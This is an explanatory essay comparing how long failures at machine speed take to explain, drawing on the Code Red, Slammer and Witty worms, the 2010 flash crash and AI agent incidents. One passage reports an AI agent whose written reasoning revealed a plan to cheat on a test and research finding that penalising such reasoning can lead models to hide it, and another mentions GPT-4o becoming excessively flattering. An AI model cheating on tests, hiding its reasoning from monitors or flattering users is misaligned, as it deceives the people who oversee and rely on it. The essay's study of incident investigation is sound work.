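# How long it takes to explain failures that happen at machine speed

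## How to compare a failure's duration with the time taken to explain it

A machine-speed failure is driven by automated systems and is mostly over before people can understand it and step in. Computer worms, which are programs that copy themselves across a network, have caused several. So have automated trading systems and, in 2026, AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by acting on computers as well as writing text. Paxson, Savage and colleagues wrote that the speed of the Slammer worm, which struck in January 2003, ended up "precluding any human-based response".

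Explaining such a failure afterwards is slow. Investigators attempt a reconstruction, using records to work out what happened, in what order and by what mechanism. Attribution is the separate task of establishing which person, firm or system set off the event or is responsible for it.

In the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large US companies fell 573 points in five minutes and then regained 543 in about a minute and a half. Two weeks later Schapiro (2010), in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, told a Senate subcommittee that the disturbance had lasted about 20 minutes. She chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, but could offer only working hypotheses about the cause and could not yet completely rule out computer hacking. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates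 US futures markets, shared the inquiry. Its *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the final official report to 30 September.

The time taken to explain a failure depends on which stage of the investigation is used as the endpoint. The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut power across much of the northeastern United States and Ontario. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Darkness Falls*, a US-Canadian team released a detailed sequence of events after 29 days, but cautioned that it did not explain why the blackout occurred or "assign fault or culpability". NYISO, the operator of New York State's grid, later wrote that people had found the cause "fairly quickly", and that collecting the data, building models and analysing the disturbance took the time. It published an interim report in January 2004, about five months after the blackout, and a further one in 2005, well over a year after it.

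### Five milestones

Reconstruction lag is the time from the end of an event to a named milestone in its explanation. Five milestones cover most cases.

| Milestone | What is true by that date | Who usually needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Someone able to act knows that something has gone wrong | Operators of the affected system |
| Containment | The failure has stopped, or someone has blocked its route, with or without an explanation | Operators, and anyone else exposed to the same fault |
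| First public account | Outsiders can read what happened, even if the account is partial or mistaken | Regulators, and operators of similar systems |
| Settled mechanism | An account of how the failure worked exists that later evidence leaves standing | Researchers, engineers, and regulators writing permanent rules |
| Attribution | Investigators or a court have established who or what set the event off or is responsible | Courts, and regulators bringing cases |

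The dates need not fall in that order, because a failure can be contained before anyone knows it is happening. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) describes how software at the Chicago exchange paused trading for five seconds, starting at 2:45:28 p.m., in the E-mini, the S&P 500 futures contract in which the crash began. The price rebounded after the pause. The software applied a preset rule about how far prices could jump, which worked without anyone knowing why they were falling.

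Containment can also come too late to matter much. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) estimates that Slammer infected more than 90 percent of the vulnerable machines on the internet within 10 minutes. Many sites were filtering out its traffic within an hour, which is quick by human standards, but the filters relieved congested networks without limiting the spread. Detection was also partly luck, because the infected machines kept sending out traffic that anyone could notice. If they had gone quiet after 10 minutes, the researchers thought it would probably have taken hours or days just to identify the attack.

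It is difficult to date the milestone at which a failure's mechanism is settled, because nobody can be sure of the explanation until later work has had a chance to overturn it. Where specialists still disagree, the lag to this milestone cannot be measured yet.

The institution that assigns responsibility for a failure is often not the one that explains it. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) determines the probable cause of transport accidents in the United States. According to NTSB's *The Investigative Process*, it does not investigate criminal activity, and local police or the FBI take the lead if a tragedy turns out to be a crime. Engineers and courts can therefore finish their work on the same failure at quite different times. A firm might also admit that its system was responsible well before anyone understands why the system behaved as it did.

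### Two measures

The obvious comparison is the ratio of reconstruction lag to event duration. If a hypothetical failure lasts 10 minutes and investigators establish its mechanism after 100 days (144,000 minutes), the ratio is 14,400.

The ratio of 14,400 doesn't show whether the lesson came in time. That depends on the interval between the failure and the next one that the same lesson could have prevented. If the invented failure repeats on day 30, the explanation comes 70 days late. If it repeats on day 300, operators have had 200 days to act on what the investigators found. The inquiry and the ratio are the same in both cases, but a second measure, the 100-day lag divided by the interval, is about 3.3 in the first case and 0.33 in the second. A value below 1 means that the explanation arrived before the repeat.

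Another weakness of the first measure is that it depends heavily on which duration is chosen. The final report on the flash crash took 147 days, which is about 10,600 times the 20 minutes that Schapiro gave for the crash, but about 42,300 times the five minutes of its steepest fall.

The second measure should compare the interval before a repeat with the lag to whichever milestone the remedy required, because not every remedy depends on a settled mechanism. Within two weeks of the flash crash, while the causes were still hypotheses, the exchanges had filed a proposed circuit breaker that would automatically pause trading in any S&P 500 stock for five minutes if its price moved 10 percent within five minutes. The NTSB can likewise issue safety recommendations at any point in an investigation. In the invented example, a crude block that operators installed on day 12 might make the repeat on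 day 30 harmless, even though the explanation would still be 70 days away.

Crude blocks can also do harm, though, which is part of the argument for waiting. Slammer arrived through a network port that little else of importance used, so sites could filter it with little disruption. Moore and colleagues pointed out that if the worm had used a port that carried web traffic, filtering could have done more harm than the worm.

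An explanation can also arrive in time and still fail to prevent the next accident. The National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004) describes two such cases. On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood their approach instructions, descended too early and flew into a mountaintop near Washington, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it and United alerted all its pilots, but no channel existed for telling other airlines. In the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a stuck relief valve confused the operators. A year and a half earlier, a similar valve had briefly misled staff at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, who documented the event and learned from it but told nobody outside. In both cases, the lag between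 the first failure and an explanation within that organisation was shorter than the interval between the two failures. A ratio of lag to interval below 1 is therefore necessary for a lesson to help, but not sufficient.

The interval between a failure and its repeat is known only after the repeat. Accidents depend partly on chance, so a long period without one after a slow inquiry may just be luck.

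### Why the ratio is large, and what machine speed adds

Almost any brief event produces an enormous ratio, because the work of investigating does not shrink along with the event. The NTSB typically publishes a preliminary report on a road crash several weeks afterwards and a final one after 12 to 24 months, according to its *Highway Accident*. A rule from the US road safety regulator, NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024), requires a car's recorder to capture the 20 seconds before a crash, up from 5. Twenty seconds is a generous estimate for the length of the crash itself, and dividing 12 to 24 months by it gives a ratio of between 1.6 and 3.2 million. Even the lower figure is some 150 times the ratio for the flash crash, but a road crash is surely not 150 times harder to explain.

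Investigators spend those months travelling, interviewing people, waiting for log books, asking manufacturers for more data, drafting a report and getting it approved. The NTSB adds that the timing depends partly on how much other work its investigators have, so some of the delay is time spent waiting for them to finish other work.

Machine speed makes several parts of this labour harder. First, nobody witnesses the steps. Schapiro described how an order in one stock could now "ricochet" to other markets and set off automated trades within milliseconds, whereas investigators of the 1987 crash could concentrate on separate transactions in one or two markets. Even people very close to the events of May 2010 saw nothing odd. Exchange-traded funds, whose shares trade like ordinary stocks, made up about 70 percent of the securities in which exchanges cancelled trades because prices had fallen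 so far. Yet the companies that ran these funds told the SEC that they had no significant problems managing them that day.

The volume of records also affects how long an explanation takes. A car's recorder, at the new rate of ten readings a second, holds 200 readings of each measurement. For the flash crash, investigators faced more than 17 million share trades in a single hour. The CFTC and SEC staff called reconstructing even a few hours of such trading "an enormous undertaking". Much of the difficulty was clerical, because trading ran in microseconds but data collection was neither standardised nor fully automated. Schapiro told the senators that, with existing tools, compiling the data that might identify large traders often took weeks or longer. A good part of a long lag can therefore pass before anyone starts testing an explanation.

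Records may also give different times for the same event. ENR's *Unreliability Continues to Haunt the Grid* recounts that investigators of the 2003 blackout found many data recorders running on unsynchronised clocks, with some simultaneous events logged as much as seven minutes apart. An error of that size is longer than the entire plunge of May 2010 and could easily make an effect appear to precede its cause. Accurate clocks would establish the order of events, but not their cause. Share prices followed the E-mini down, but Schapiro warned that this sequence did not show what had triggered the fall.

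Finally, the actors are programs, which investigators usually can't interview. They can ask a driver what she saw and why she braked, but for a worm or a trading program they have only the code and whatever logs somebody kept. AI agents are a partial exception, since many of them write out their reasoning as they work. The nearest thing to an interview is the transcript, the stored record of an agent's written reasoning, its actions and their results. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that investigators need this reasoning along with activity logs, system documentation and details of the agent's tools, and they note that public incident databases, which rely on voluntary reports, usually lack it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) gives a longer list that includes the state of the agent's memory and the intermediate states of any sub-agents it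 used.

A transcript is weaker than testimony in that training can affect how much it reveals. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which an OpenAI agent's written reasoning showed its plan to cheat on a test, but in which penalising such reasoning during training could lead models to hide the behaviour. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims that nobody can do a detailed failure analysis of what goes wrong inside an AI's mind, because AIs are "grown and not crafted". This is too strong as a claim about every level of explanation, since a transcript can establish which commands an agent ran and in what order. It has more force as a claim about why the model was disposed to run them. When an update in April 2025 made OpenAI's GPT-4o model excessively flattering, the company could say only that several training changes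 "may have played a part" in combination. For an AI failure, a settled mechanism can therefore mean either the sequence of actions or the source of the disposition, and the two may be established at very different times.

Software failures are in some ways easier to investigate than physical accidents, which may destroy the evidence or kill the witnesses. A software failure often leaves the system intact, and if logs were kept, investigators can often still read them.

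### Warning shots and precursors

A warning shot is a limited failure that could prompt action by showing that a larger one is possible. Writers on AI risk disagree about how large it has to be. A topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum reserves the term for a global catastrophe that happens to reduce existential risk by raising concern, and uses "warning sign" for lesser events. In a 2020 LessWrong discussion, *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?*, one participant considered requiring the event to change the minds of half of all current sceptics, but objected that even COVID-19 would probably fail that test as a warning about pandemics. Journalists use the term much more loosely. For example, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reported that many people had applied it to an incident that July.

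The looser sense of "warning shot" is better for comparing failures. If an event counts as a warning shot only when people heed it, then by definition nobody ignores one, and the comparison can't help us find out whether people do.

A precursor is an earlier, smaller sign of the same fault, whether people recognise it at the time or only afterwards. The National Academy of Engineering's committee defined the term more widely, as any conditions, events and sequences that lead up to an accident, while the US nuclear regulator counts only events above a set severity. Precursors are ambiguous under any of these definitions, because a near miss is evidence both that something went wrong and that the safeguards held. The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003 after a piece of insulating foam had pierced its wing. By then, cameras had recorded foam strikes on 65 of the 79 missions with usable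 images, and NASA's engineers and managers had increasingly come to regard them as an acceptable risk. Such signs look unmistakable after an accident, partly because of hindsight bias, the tendency to believe that whatever happened was always likely.

For AI agents, it is still unclear whether investigators can reach the milestone a remedy depends on before the next failure that the remedy would have prevented. It is also unclear whether the lesson would then reach the developers and operators who need it in time for them to use it.

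## Code Red and Slammer: how worms were reconstructed, 2001–2005

A worm spreads by exploiting a flaw in software that accepts messages from the internet. An infected machine sends another machine a message built to trigger the flaw. The second machine then runs part of the message as a program, which starts sending out the same message. Nobody has to open an attachment or click on anything. Code Red (2001), Slammer (2003) and Witty (2004) all found their victims by random scanning, in which each copy generated random-looking numbers and tried them as internet addresses, one after another.

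Most of those addresses had no computer behind them, and the traffic sent to them made the worms measurable. A network telescope is a block of unused internet addresses whose incoming traffic researchers record. Hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to send anything there, so almost everything that arrives comes from an attack, a misconfigured machine or a worm. CAIDA, an internet measurement group at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, used a telescope of about 16.7 million addresses, or 1/256 of all internet addresses at the time.

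### What a telescope can measure

A single random probe misses a telescope of that size with probability 255/256. A thousand independent probes all miss it with probability (255/256)^1000, or about 2 percent. So the chance that the telescope has received at least one probe from a machine that has sent 1,000 is

1 − (255/256)^1000 ≈ 0.98.

After only ten probes the chance is below 4 percent.

Code Red sent about 11 probes a second from each infected machine. In *Network Telescopes*, Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2004) calculated how long probes from a machine sending 10 a second would take to reach telescopes of different sizes. A telescope covering 1/256 of all addresses receives its first probe after 25.6 seconds on average, and within 1.3 minutes in 95 percent of cases. A telescope covering 1/65,536 of addresses needs five and a half hours to reach the same 95 percent, and a single address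 would receive its first probe after more than 13 years on average. Researchers can also estimate a worm's total traffic by multiplying what arrives at the 1/256 telescope by 256.

All this assumes that a worm is equally likely to pick any address, but worm writers often made mistakes in the code that picked addresses. Programs usually produce "random" numbers with a formula that starts from a value called the seed and turns each number into the next, so two programs with the same formula and seed produce identical lists. Mistakes in choosing addresses helped investigators with Witty and the first version of Code Red but hindered them with Slammer.

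### Code Red in July 2001

On 18 June 2001 the security firm eEye Digital Security published details of a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first version of Code Red, which exploited the flaw, appeared on 12 July. It spread slowly because its random number generator used fixed seeds, so every newly infected machine worked through the same lists of addresses, most of which earlier copies had already tried.

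Ryan Permeh and Marc Maiffret at eEye received logs of the attacks on 13 July and, according to CAIDA's *Code-Red Worms*, worked through the night to analyze the worm's code. eEye published its analysis on 17 July. Worm investigators have an advantage over most accident investigators because a worm sends a complete copy of its code to every machine it attacks.

The fixed seeds also let CAIDA's researchers identify infected machines with unusual confidence. Moore, Shannon and claffy report in the full study, *Code-Red*, that each infected machine probed the same 23 addresses in their telescope. They confirmed the pattern by rebuilding the worm's number generator. They also found that the first three machines to probe the telescope were not on any list the generator could produce in its early stages, so somebody had presumably infected them by hand to start the outbreak. Two appeared to be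 in the United States and one in Foshan, in southern China. Code Red defaced some web pages with the words "Hacked by Chinese", but the researchers found no evidence connecting Chinese hackers to it.

A second version began to spread at about 10:00 UTC on 19 July, with a random seed so that each copy tried different addresses. It infected more than 359,000 machines in under 14 hours, at a peak rate of over 2,000 a minute. At midnight UTC it stopped spreading, as programmed, and began flooding the White House website with traffic. The attack failed because the worm's code contained the web server's numeric address instead of its name. SDSC's *CAIDA Network Researchers Track the Worldwide Spread of the "Code Red" Worm* (2001) reports that the White House webmaster, alerted to the problem, moved the site to another address. Someone had to read the code to learn the target in advance, because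 traffic measurements could not have identified it before the flood began.

SDSC's announcement, which carried CAIDA's first measurements, is dated 24 July, about five days after the outbreak. The figures had gaps, partly because the university's network staff had installed a filter to relieve congestion at 16:30 UTC on 19 July, close to the peak, and the filter cut off the telescope's view. Moore and Shannon (2001), in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)*, filled this gap with sampled traffic records from the filtering router and data from the Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory. They could not tell how long the worm had kept infecting 2,000 machines a minute. An apparent burst of 7,700 infections in one minute came from a half-hour gap in the records.

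The full study appeared at a conference in November 2002, almost 16 months after the outbreak. It drew on 45 days of data, and much of its new material was about the infected machines. In the first half of August, about two million addresses sent out worm traffic, but no more than 143,000 were active in any ten-minute period. Many internet providers gave customers a new address each time they connected, so one infected machine could appear under many addresses. The researchers concluded that counting addresses becomes unreliable after about 24 hours. They also found that the number of infected machines rose at around eight in the morning, local time, and fell in the evening. Production web servers stay on overnight, so many of the infected machines were probably office computers whose owners didn't know they were running a web server.

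Those findings explained why so many people had failed to patch. Operators had not needed them, though, to know which patch to install.

### A repeat with a known date

Code Red was programmed to spread only from the 1st to the 19th of each month. It should have stopped spreading everywhere after 19 July, but *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (Staniford, Paxson and Weaver, 2002) explains that some infected machines kept spreading it because their clocks were wrong. Unusually for a failure, anyone who had followed the analysis could therefore expect it to resume at midnight UTC on 1 August, 12 days after the first outbreak stopped.

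CAIDA used the time to check whether people were patching their machines. Each day from 24 July, its researchers picked 10,000 of the 359,000 infected addresses at random and tested whether the machine there was still vulnerable. Up to 31 July the patched share grew by an average of only 1.5 percent a day, despite what the researchers called unprecedented news coverage. On 30 July claffy (2001), in *Hard data on network impact of the "Code Red" worm?*, warned a mailing list of network operators that "the patch rate is as slow as we feared". She expected between 100,000 and 300,000 infected machines within a few hours of the restart, asked whether operators had contingency plans, and offered to publish patching figures for each network. She also warned that if operators filtered web traffic to vulnerable machines, those machines might be unable to download the patch.

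The worm returned on schedule, and by the end of 1 August CAIDA had counted about 275,000 infected addresses, roughly three-quarters of July's total. Patching sped up only then, and the patched share in the survey rose from 32 to 64 percent. If the July rate of 1.5 percent a day means percentage points, the same rise would have taken another three weeks at that rate.

How much the 12 days of warning achieved depends on whose estimate one accepts. Staniford and colleagues worked from the speed of the outbreak. In their model, if *a* is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, then

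da/dt = K·a·(1 − a),

where K is the number of new victims that each infected machine finds per hour at the start, when almost every vulnerable machine is still uninfected. K should shrink in proportion to the number of vulnerable machines. It was about 1.8 on 19 July and 0.7 on 1 August, from which they inferred that people had fixed slightly more than half the systems. CAIDA's survey gives about a third. The survey is probably the better guide, since it tested the machines, whereas filtering by internet providers would also have slowed the worm without anyone patching anything. Even so, a third is a long way from nothing, and the August outbreak would presumably have been larger without it.

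CAIDA's first figures came out about four days after the July outbreak stopped, so the ratio of lag to interval was about a third, well below 1. The patch had existed since 26 June. Both the explanation and the patch were available in time, but there was no way to get hundreds of thousands of people, many of them unaware that they had a problem, to act on either.

On 4 August an unrelated worm called CodeRedII began to exploit the same flaw in machines that were still unpatched, and it installed a back door that gave outsiders full control. CAIDA's telescope showed no visible change when CodeRedII arrived, because the worm sent only one probe in eight to a completely random address and concentrated the rest near the infected machine. On 18 September came Nimda, a worm that spread in at least five ways, including through the back doors that CodeRedII had left. Almost a year later, Staniford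 and colleagues wrote that researchers knew how Nimda spread but still not everything it could do, even though they had a copy of its code.

### Slammer in January 2003

Slammer attacked Microsoft's database software, starting slightly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003. It spread much faster than Code Red, which had to open a connection to every address it tried and then wait for a reply or a time-out. Slammer fitted into one packet, the small unit in which the internet carries data, and required no reply. Each infected machine could therefore send copies as fast as its connection allowed, about 4,000 a second on average in the early phase. Moore and colleagues estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute, against about 37 minutes for Code Red. After about three minutes the worm was scanning more than 55 million addresses a second.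 Its growth then slowed because its own traffic was clogging the networks.

Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic alone disabled cash machines at Bank of America and the data-entry terminals of the emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington, according to reports collected in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003).

The researchers could say how fast Slammer had scanned, but not how many machines it had infected. The reason was a pair of programming errors. The worm's author had meant to use a common formula for random numbers,

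x′ = (214013·x + 2531011) mod 2^32,

which passes through every possible 32-bit number, and so every possible address, before it repeats. The author got the added constant wrong, apparently through a slip in writing a negative number, and then used the wrong instruction to clear a register, so that leftover data changed the constant again. The result was always an even number, which breaks the formula.

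A toy version with eight addresses (0 to 7) shows why. The rule "multiply by 5, add 1, and keep the remainder after dividing by 8" runs through 0, 1, 6, 7, 4, 5, 2 and 3 before returning to 0. If the rule adds 2 instead, a copy that starts at 0 visits only 0, 2, 4 and 6, and one that starts at 1 visits only 1, 7, 5 and 3. A telescope at address 4 would never receive a probe from half of the infected machines, however long it ran.

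Slammer's full-sized formula had the same defect, so many copies could never reach the addresses that researchers were monitoring. The researchers were also monitoring only about 1/16,384 of the internet. They could still estimate the scanning rate, because copies started from many different seeds and, across all of them, every address was about equally likely to come up. Their count of infected machines was incomplete. The monitors recorded 74,856 distinct addresses in the first 30 minutes, which the researchers treated as a minimum, and the true total is still unknown.

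They posted their preliminary analysis to network operators on 31 January, six days after the worm appeared. That evening Updegrove (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm*, forwarded it to security staff at other universities, remarking that it supported what his own university had inferred from its logs. The journal article followed in the July–August issue of *IEEE Security & Privacy*. Most of the six months in between went into publishing the explanation in a journal, since the January text already contained the scanning rate, the 10-minute figure, the minimum count and the faulty generator. The article added some background on telescopes and a short discussion of who might have written the worm.

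### What a quicker analysis could have changed

Slammer also used a known flaw. David Litchfield, a security researcher, had found it in July 2002, and Microsoft had released a patch before the flaw became public. Staniford and colleagues had foreseen this speed in August 2002, when they argued that a worm could scan as fast as its victims' connections allowed. They described a "Warhol worm" that would infect most vulnerable machines in a few minutes to an hour, and a "flash worm" that would do so in tens of seconds, too fast for any human response.

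They had expected an attacker to reach such speeds partly by preparing a hit list of perhaps 10,000 to 50,000 promising targets, which would get the worm past the slow early phase. Slammer reached those speeds with plain random scanning. They were right about the speed but, if anything, overestimated how sophisticated the worm would need to be.

Even if the analysis of 31 January had been ready when the worm was released, operators would have had only minutes to use it. At 8.5 seconds per doubling, growing from one infected machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, or roughly two and a quarter minutes. Congestion stretched the real outbreak to about ten minutes. An operator who received a perfect explanation in the third minute would still have had to read it, believe it and reconfigure a network before most of the damage was done. The filters required only the worm's port number, and they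 still came too late to protect the machines.

Patching beforehand would have done far more, but the worm would probably still have spread too fast for people to stop it. In the model above, the growth rate is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines, so patching nine-tenths of them would have lengthened the doubling time to about 85 seconds and left some 7,500 machines vulnerable. Starting from a single machine, the worm could have infected them all in roughly 18 minutes. This calculation is crude, but it supports the researchers' conclusion that defences against such worms had to be automatic.

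A faster reconstruction of Slammer would therefore have changed very little on 25 January. It might have mattered for a later worm if somebody had built those automatic defences first, but the six-day delay was negligible compared with the 14 months before Witty.

### Witty and the machine that launched it

Witty attacked firewall and intrusion-detection products made by Internet Security Systems (ISS). It started at about 04:45 UTC on 20 March 2004 and infected some 12,000 machines in 75 minutes. Unlike Slammer, it was destructive. Each copy sent 20,000 packets, tried to overwrite a random part of a disk, and repeated this cycle until the machine crashed.

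A fix existed before Witty too, but this is weaker evidence of user neglect than it was for Slammer. According to Weaver and Ellis (2004), in *Analyzing the Attacker*, eEye found the flaw on 8 March, ISS released corrected versions the next day, and eEye announced the flaw publicly on 18 March, less than 48 hours before the worm. The release notes for BlackICE, one of the products, did not mention a security fix, so customers who hadn't yet updated had no particular reason to hurry until the day before the attack. Everyone infected had also taken the trouble to install security software. Shannon and Moore (2004), in *The Spread of the Witty Worm*, took this as proof that relying on users to apply patches had failed.

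Shannon and Moore's analysis was online by 26 March, and Willison (2004) recommended it to readers the next day in *It's only going to get worse*. It got the speed and scale right. The telescope had recorded 110 infected machines within the first ten seconds, and Shannon and Moore put the odds of one copy infecting so many so quickly at less than 1 in 10^607. They concluded that the worm had been launched using either a hit list or a set of machines the attacker already controlled.

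The most ambitious reconstruction of any of these worms came a year later, and by late May 2005 security specialists were discussing it on the page of Schneier (2005), *Analysis of the Witty Worm*. Kumar, Paxson and Weaver (2005), in *Exploiting Underlying Structure for Detailed Reconstruction of an Internet-scale Event*, realised that the worm's packets revealed the state of its random number generator. Witty correctly implemented the formula that Slammer's author had got wrong. To build a target address, it joined the upper half of one random number to the upper half of the next, and it took the port from the upper half of a third number.

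Every packet at the telescope therefore contained half of each of three consecutive numbers. The missing half of the first number could take only 65,536 values. The researchers tried them all, ran the formula forward from each, and compared the results with the rest of the packet. On average about two candidates matched the second number, and only one ever matched the third as well. The researchers could work out exactly where a machine was in its sequence from a single packet, and they could also run the formula backwards.

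Each packet used up four random numbers, so the distance between two packets in the random-number sequence showed how many the machine had sent in between, even though the telescope received at most about four in every thousand. The researchers used that count to work out the speed of the machine's connection. Whenever a copy of the worm successfully opened a disk, it took a new seed from the number of milliseconds since the machine had last started. The researchers recovered those seeds for several hundred victims and worked out when each computer had last been rebooted. For a smaller group, they also counted the disks.

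The researchers also found that joining two half-numbers had left about 10 percent of all addresses unreachable, and that one source of worm packets did not follow the formula. It sent to addresses whose second half repeated the first, and its packets were all the same length, whereas Witty varied the length. It first appeared near the very start of the outbreak. They concluded that this machine was running a separate program for launching the worm. They called it Patient Zero, although it was the source of the infection rather than its first victim. Its address belonged to a European consumer internet provider, and the researchers passed the address to law enforcement.

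Kumar and colleagues were much less successful with the 110 early victims. Many were at a US military installation, and they had all restarted 29 days before the attack. The researchers concluded that these machines formed a hit list and speculated that the attacker was an ISS insider who knew which customers used the product. They considered a more innocent explanation, that the machines were sensors watching traffic to large blocks of addresses, since such a sensor can catch the worm from a packet sent to any address in its block. They rejected this because many of the machines had started scanning before any worm packet reached even their own block of 65,536 addresses.

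The innocent explanation was correct. On the tenth anniversary of the worm, Errata Security (2014), the blog of the programmer who had created BlackICE, explained that the addresses belonged to Fort Huachuca in Arizona, which ran intrusion sensors for the rest of the Army. The sensors were at other bases and monitored traffic there, and only their management addresses belonged to the fort. Checking the fort's own address block for worm packets had therefore tested the wrong place. The figure of 1 in 10^607 did not apply either, because it assumed that a machine could catch the worm only through its own address.

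The blog also described a direct test for a hit list. The launching program sent packets of 647 bytes, but Witty padded every packet to at least 768 bytes with whatever was in the machine's memory. Each machine that the attacker infected directly would therefore have added at least 121 bytes from its own memory, which all its descendants then copied. A hit list of a hundred machines should have produced about a hundred different versions of those bytes, but the packets contained only two. Nearly all later infections descended from one of the two machines that added them, through several generations in the first half-second.

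The programmer had an obvious interest in clearing his former company of an inside job. But anyone with a full packet log can repeat the test, and the researchers have since conceded that the deployment of sensors was that large. Errata Security's *Witty 10 Years Later* (2014) recalls a failed attempt to persuade the Army that it had not been the target, and says that many in the military still believed it had. It also says the flaw came from careless code that programmers had added while working out an undocumented message format. They intended the code only for test versions, but it went into the finished product by mistake.

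### Which milestones took days and which took years

| | Code Red, second version | Slammer | Witty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start (UTC) | 19 July 2001 | 25 January 2003 | 20 March 2004 |
| Main course | Under 14 hours | About 10 minutes | About 75 minutes |
| Fix available | 23 days earlier | About six months earlier | 11 days earlier, with the flaw public for less than two |
| Detection | Same day | Within an hour | Within 12 hours |
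| Containment | Built-in stop at midnight; worm returned on 1 August | Filters within an hour, after the spread | Filters, repairs and crashing disks; half the machines silent after 12 hours |
| First public measurements | 5 days | 6 days | Within a week |
| Fuller study | November 2002, almost 16 months | July–August 2003, about six months | 2005, about 14 months |
| Mechanism settled | Within days for the way it spread | 6 days, except the number of victims | Within a week for the way it spread; 10 years for the first seconds |
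| Author identified | No | No | No |

A usable account of how each of the three worms spread was public within a week. The impression that explaining them took months comes largely from the dates on the best-known papers. The later Code Red study needed time because part of its subject was how people behaved in August. The Witty reconstruction needed time for other reasons. Kumar and colleagues wrote that the work was laborious and that at first they had not suspected that many of their measurements were possible. It is not clear that more staff or better records would have produced the ideas for those measurements sooner.

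No investigator appears to have publicly identified who wrote Code Red, Slammer or Witty. For Slammer, Moore and colleagues had almost no evidence. Its author had borrowed much of the code from a published example and left no comments or variable names that might have hinted at a native language, and nobody found the machine where the outbreak began. Researchers had three likely starting points for Code Red and a single address for Witty, but an attacker can work through a chain of hijacked computers, so even the right address may lead only to another victim. Ten years after Witty, the creator of BlackICE offered a guess about who wrote it but admitted to having no proof.

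## The 2010 flash crash and the five-month official report

A futures contract commits two parties to trade something at a fixed price on a later date. The E-mini is a futures contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index. An investor who owns a lot of US shares and fears a fall can hedge by selling E-minis instead of the shares. If the market drops, the profit on the E-minis offsets some of the loss. The official inquiry eventually traced the crash of 6 May 2010 to one very large hedge, made when investors were nervous.

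All E-minis trade on a single electronic exchange in Chicago, owned by CME Group. The exchange's order book lists every offer to buy or sell that nobody has yet accepted, sorted by price. Suppose buyers are waiting for 100 contracts at 1,100 points, 100 at 1,099, and 100 at each point below that. An order to sell 250 contracts at once uses up the first two groups and half of the third, so the last contract sells for 1,098. If buyers wanted only ten contracts at each price, the same order would drive the price down to 1,076. Traders call the quantity waiting in the book its depth, and they call a market liquid if it can take large orders without much change in price.

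High-frequency trading firms supply much of that depth. Their programs place and cancel orders many times a second, buying from one trader and selling to another moments later, and the firms try not to hold much at any time. They will buy from a large seller, but they expect to sell the contracts within minutes.

### The afternoon of 6 May

Worries about Greek debt had unsettled investors since the morning, but until about 2:30 p.m. New York time the market's losses were typical of a bad day. The decline then steepened, and at about 2:40 prices began to fall extremely fast. At an advisory committee meeting on 24 May, staff said the Dow was 3.9 percent below the previous day's close at 2:42 and 9.16 percent below it at 2:47 (SEC, 2010). The E-mini lost more than 5 percent in about five minutes and reached its low of 1,056 points at 2:45:28.

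At that moment the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds, as it does when a run of stop orders would move the E-mini more than six points. Many investors use stop orders to sell automatically once the price falls to a set level, and each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next. By 2:50 the price was back at 1,096, and by 2:53 it had reached 1,118.

Most of the damage to individual shares came after futures prices had started to recover. CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th* (2010), issued four days after the crash, reports that Procter & Gamble reached its low of $39.37 at 2:47:15. The consulting firm Accenture sold for one cent at 2:47:54, almost two and a half minutes after futures hit their low.

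Accenture shares could sell for a cent because of stub quotes. Exchanges required market makers, the firms that stand ready to trade a share, to display a price for buying and a price for selling. A market maker who didn't want to trade could comply with a stub quote, such as an offer to buy at one cent. Nobody expected anyone to accept, but when the real buyers withdrew, an automatic order to sell at the best available price was filled at the stub quote. Some buyers likewise paid stub prices of as much as $100,000 a share.

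Procter & Gamble's fall is harder to understand, because its price went down over several minutes and never came near a stub quote. Berman (2010), one of the SEC staff who carried out the inquiry, writes in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* that the stock was already down 23 percent in the minute before its low. The loss then grew to 36 percent as almost 500,000 shares traded. Berman asked how buyers across the whole market could have failed to put up $25 million for shares in one of the largest US companies at a 23 percent discount. Within five minutes the price had risen by more than 25 percent.

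About 86 percent of securities stayed within 10 percent of their 2:40 p.m. price. The existing market-wide circuit breakers did not halt trading because they required the Dow to fall 10 percent, or 20 percent after 2:30 p.m. The Dow closed down 3.2 percent.

Exchanges cancelled the share trades made at the most extreme prices after the crash. Nasdaq cancelled trades at prices more than 60 percent away from the market, so the rule did not cover an investor who had sold at half price. Many share trades were still unsettled on 10 May. The Chicago exchange cancelled no trades in stock index futures.

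### A seller within five days, but no cause

The regulators found the large seller within days. Gary Gensler, who chaired the CFTC, described its trading to a House subcommittee on 11 May. Reuters identified the seller on 14 May as Waddell & Reed, a mutual fund company in Kansas, according to *Last week's flash crash catalyzed by one firm* (Barr, 2010). The official reports did not name the company, because US law generally forbids the CFTC from disclosing information about individual traders.

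Waddell & Reed denied causing any disruption. In a statement reported in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the company said that it was one of about 250 firms trading E-minis during the sell-off, that the market normally absorbed trades of this size easily, and that the price had risen during part of its selling.

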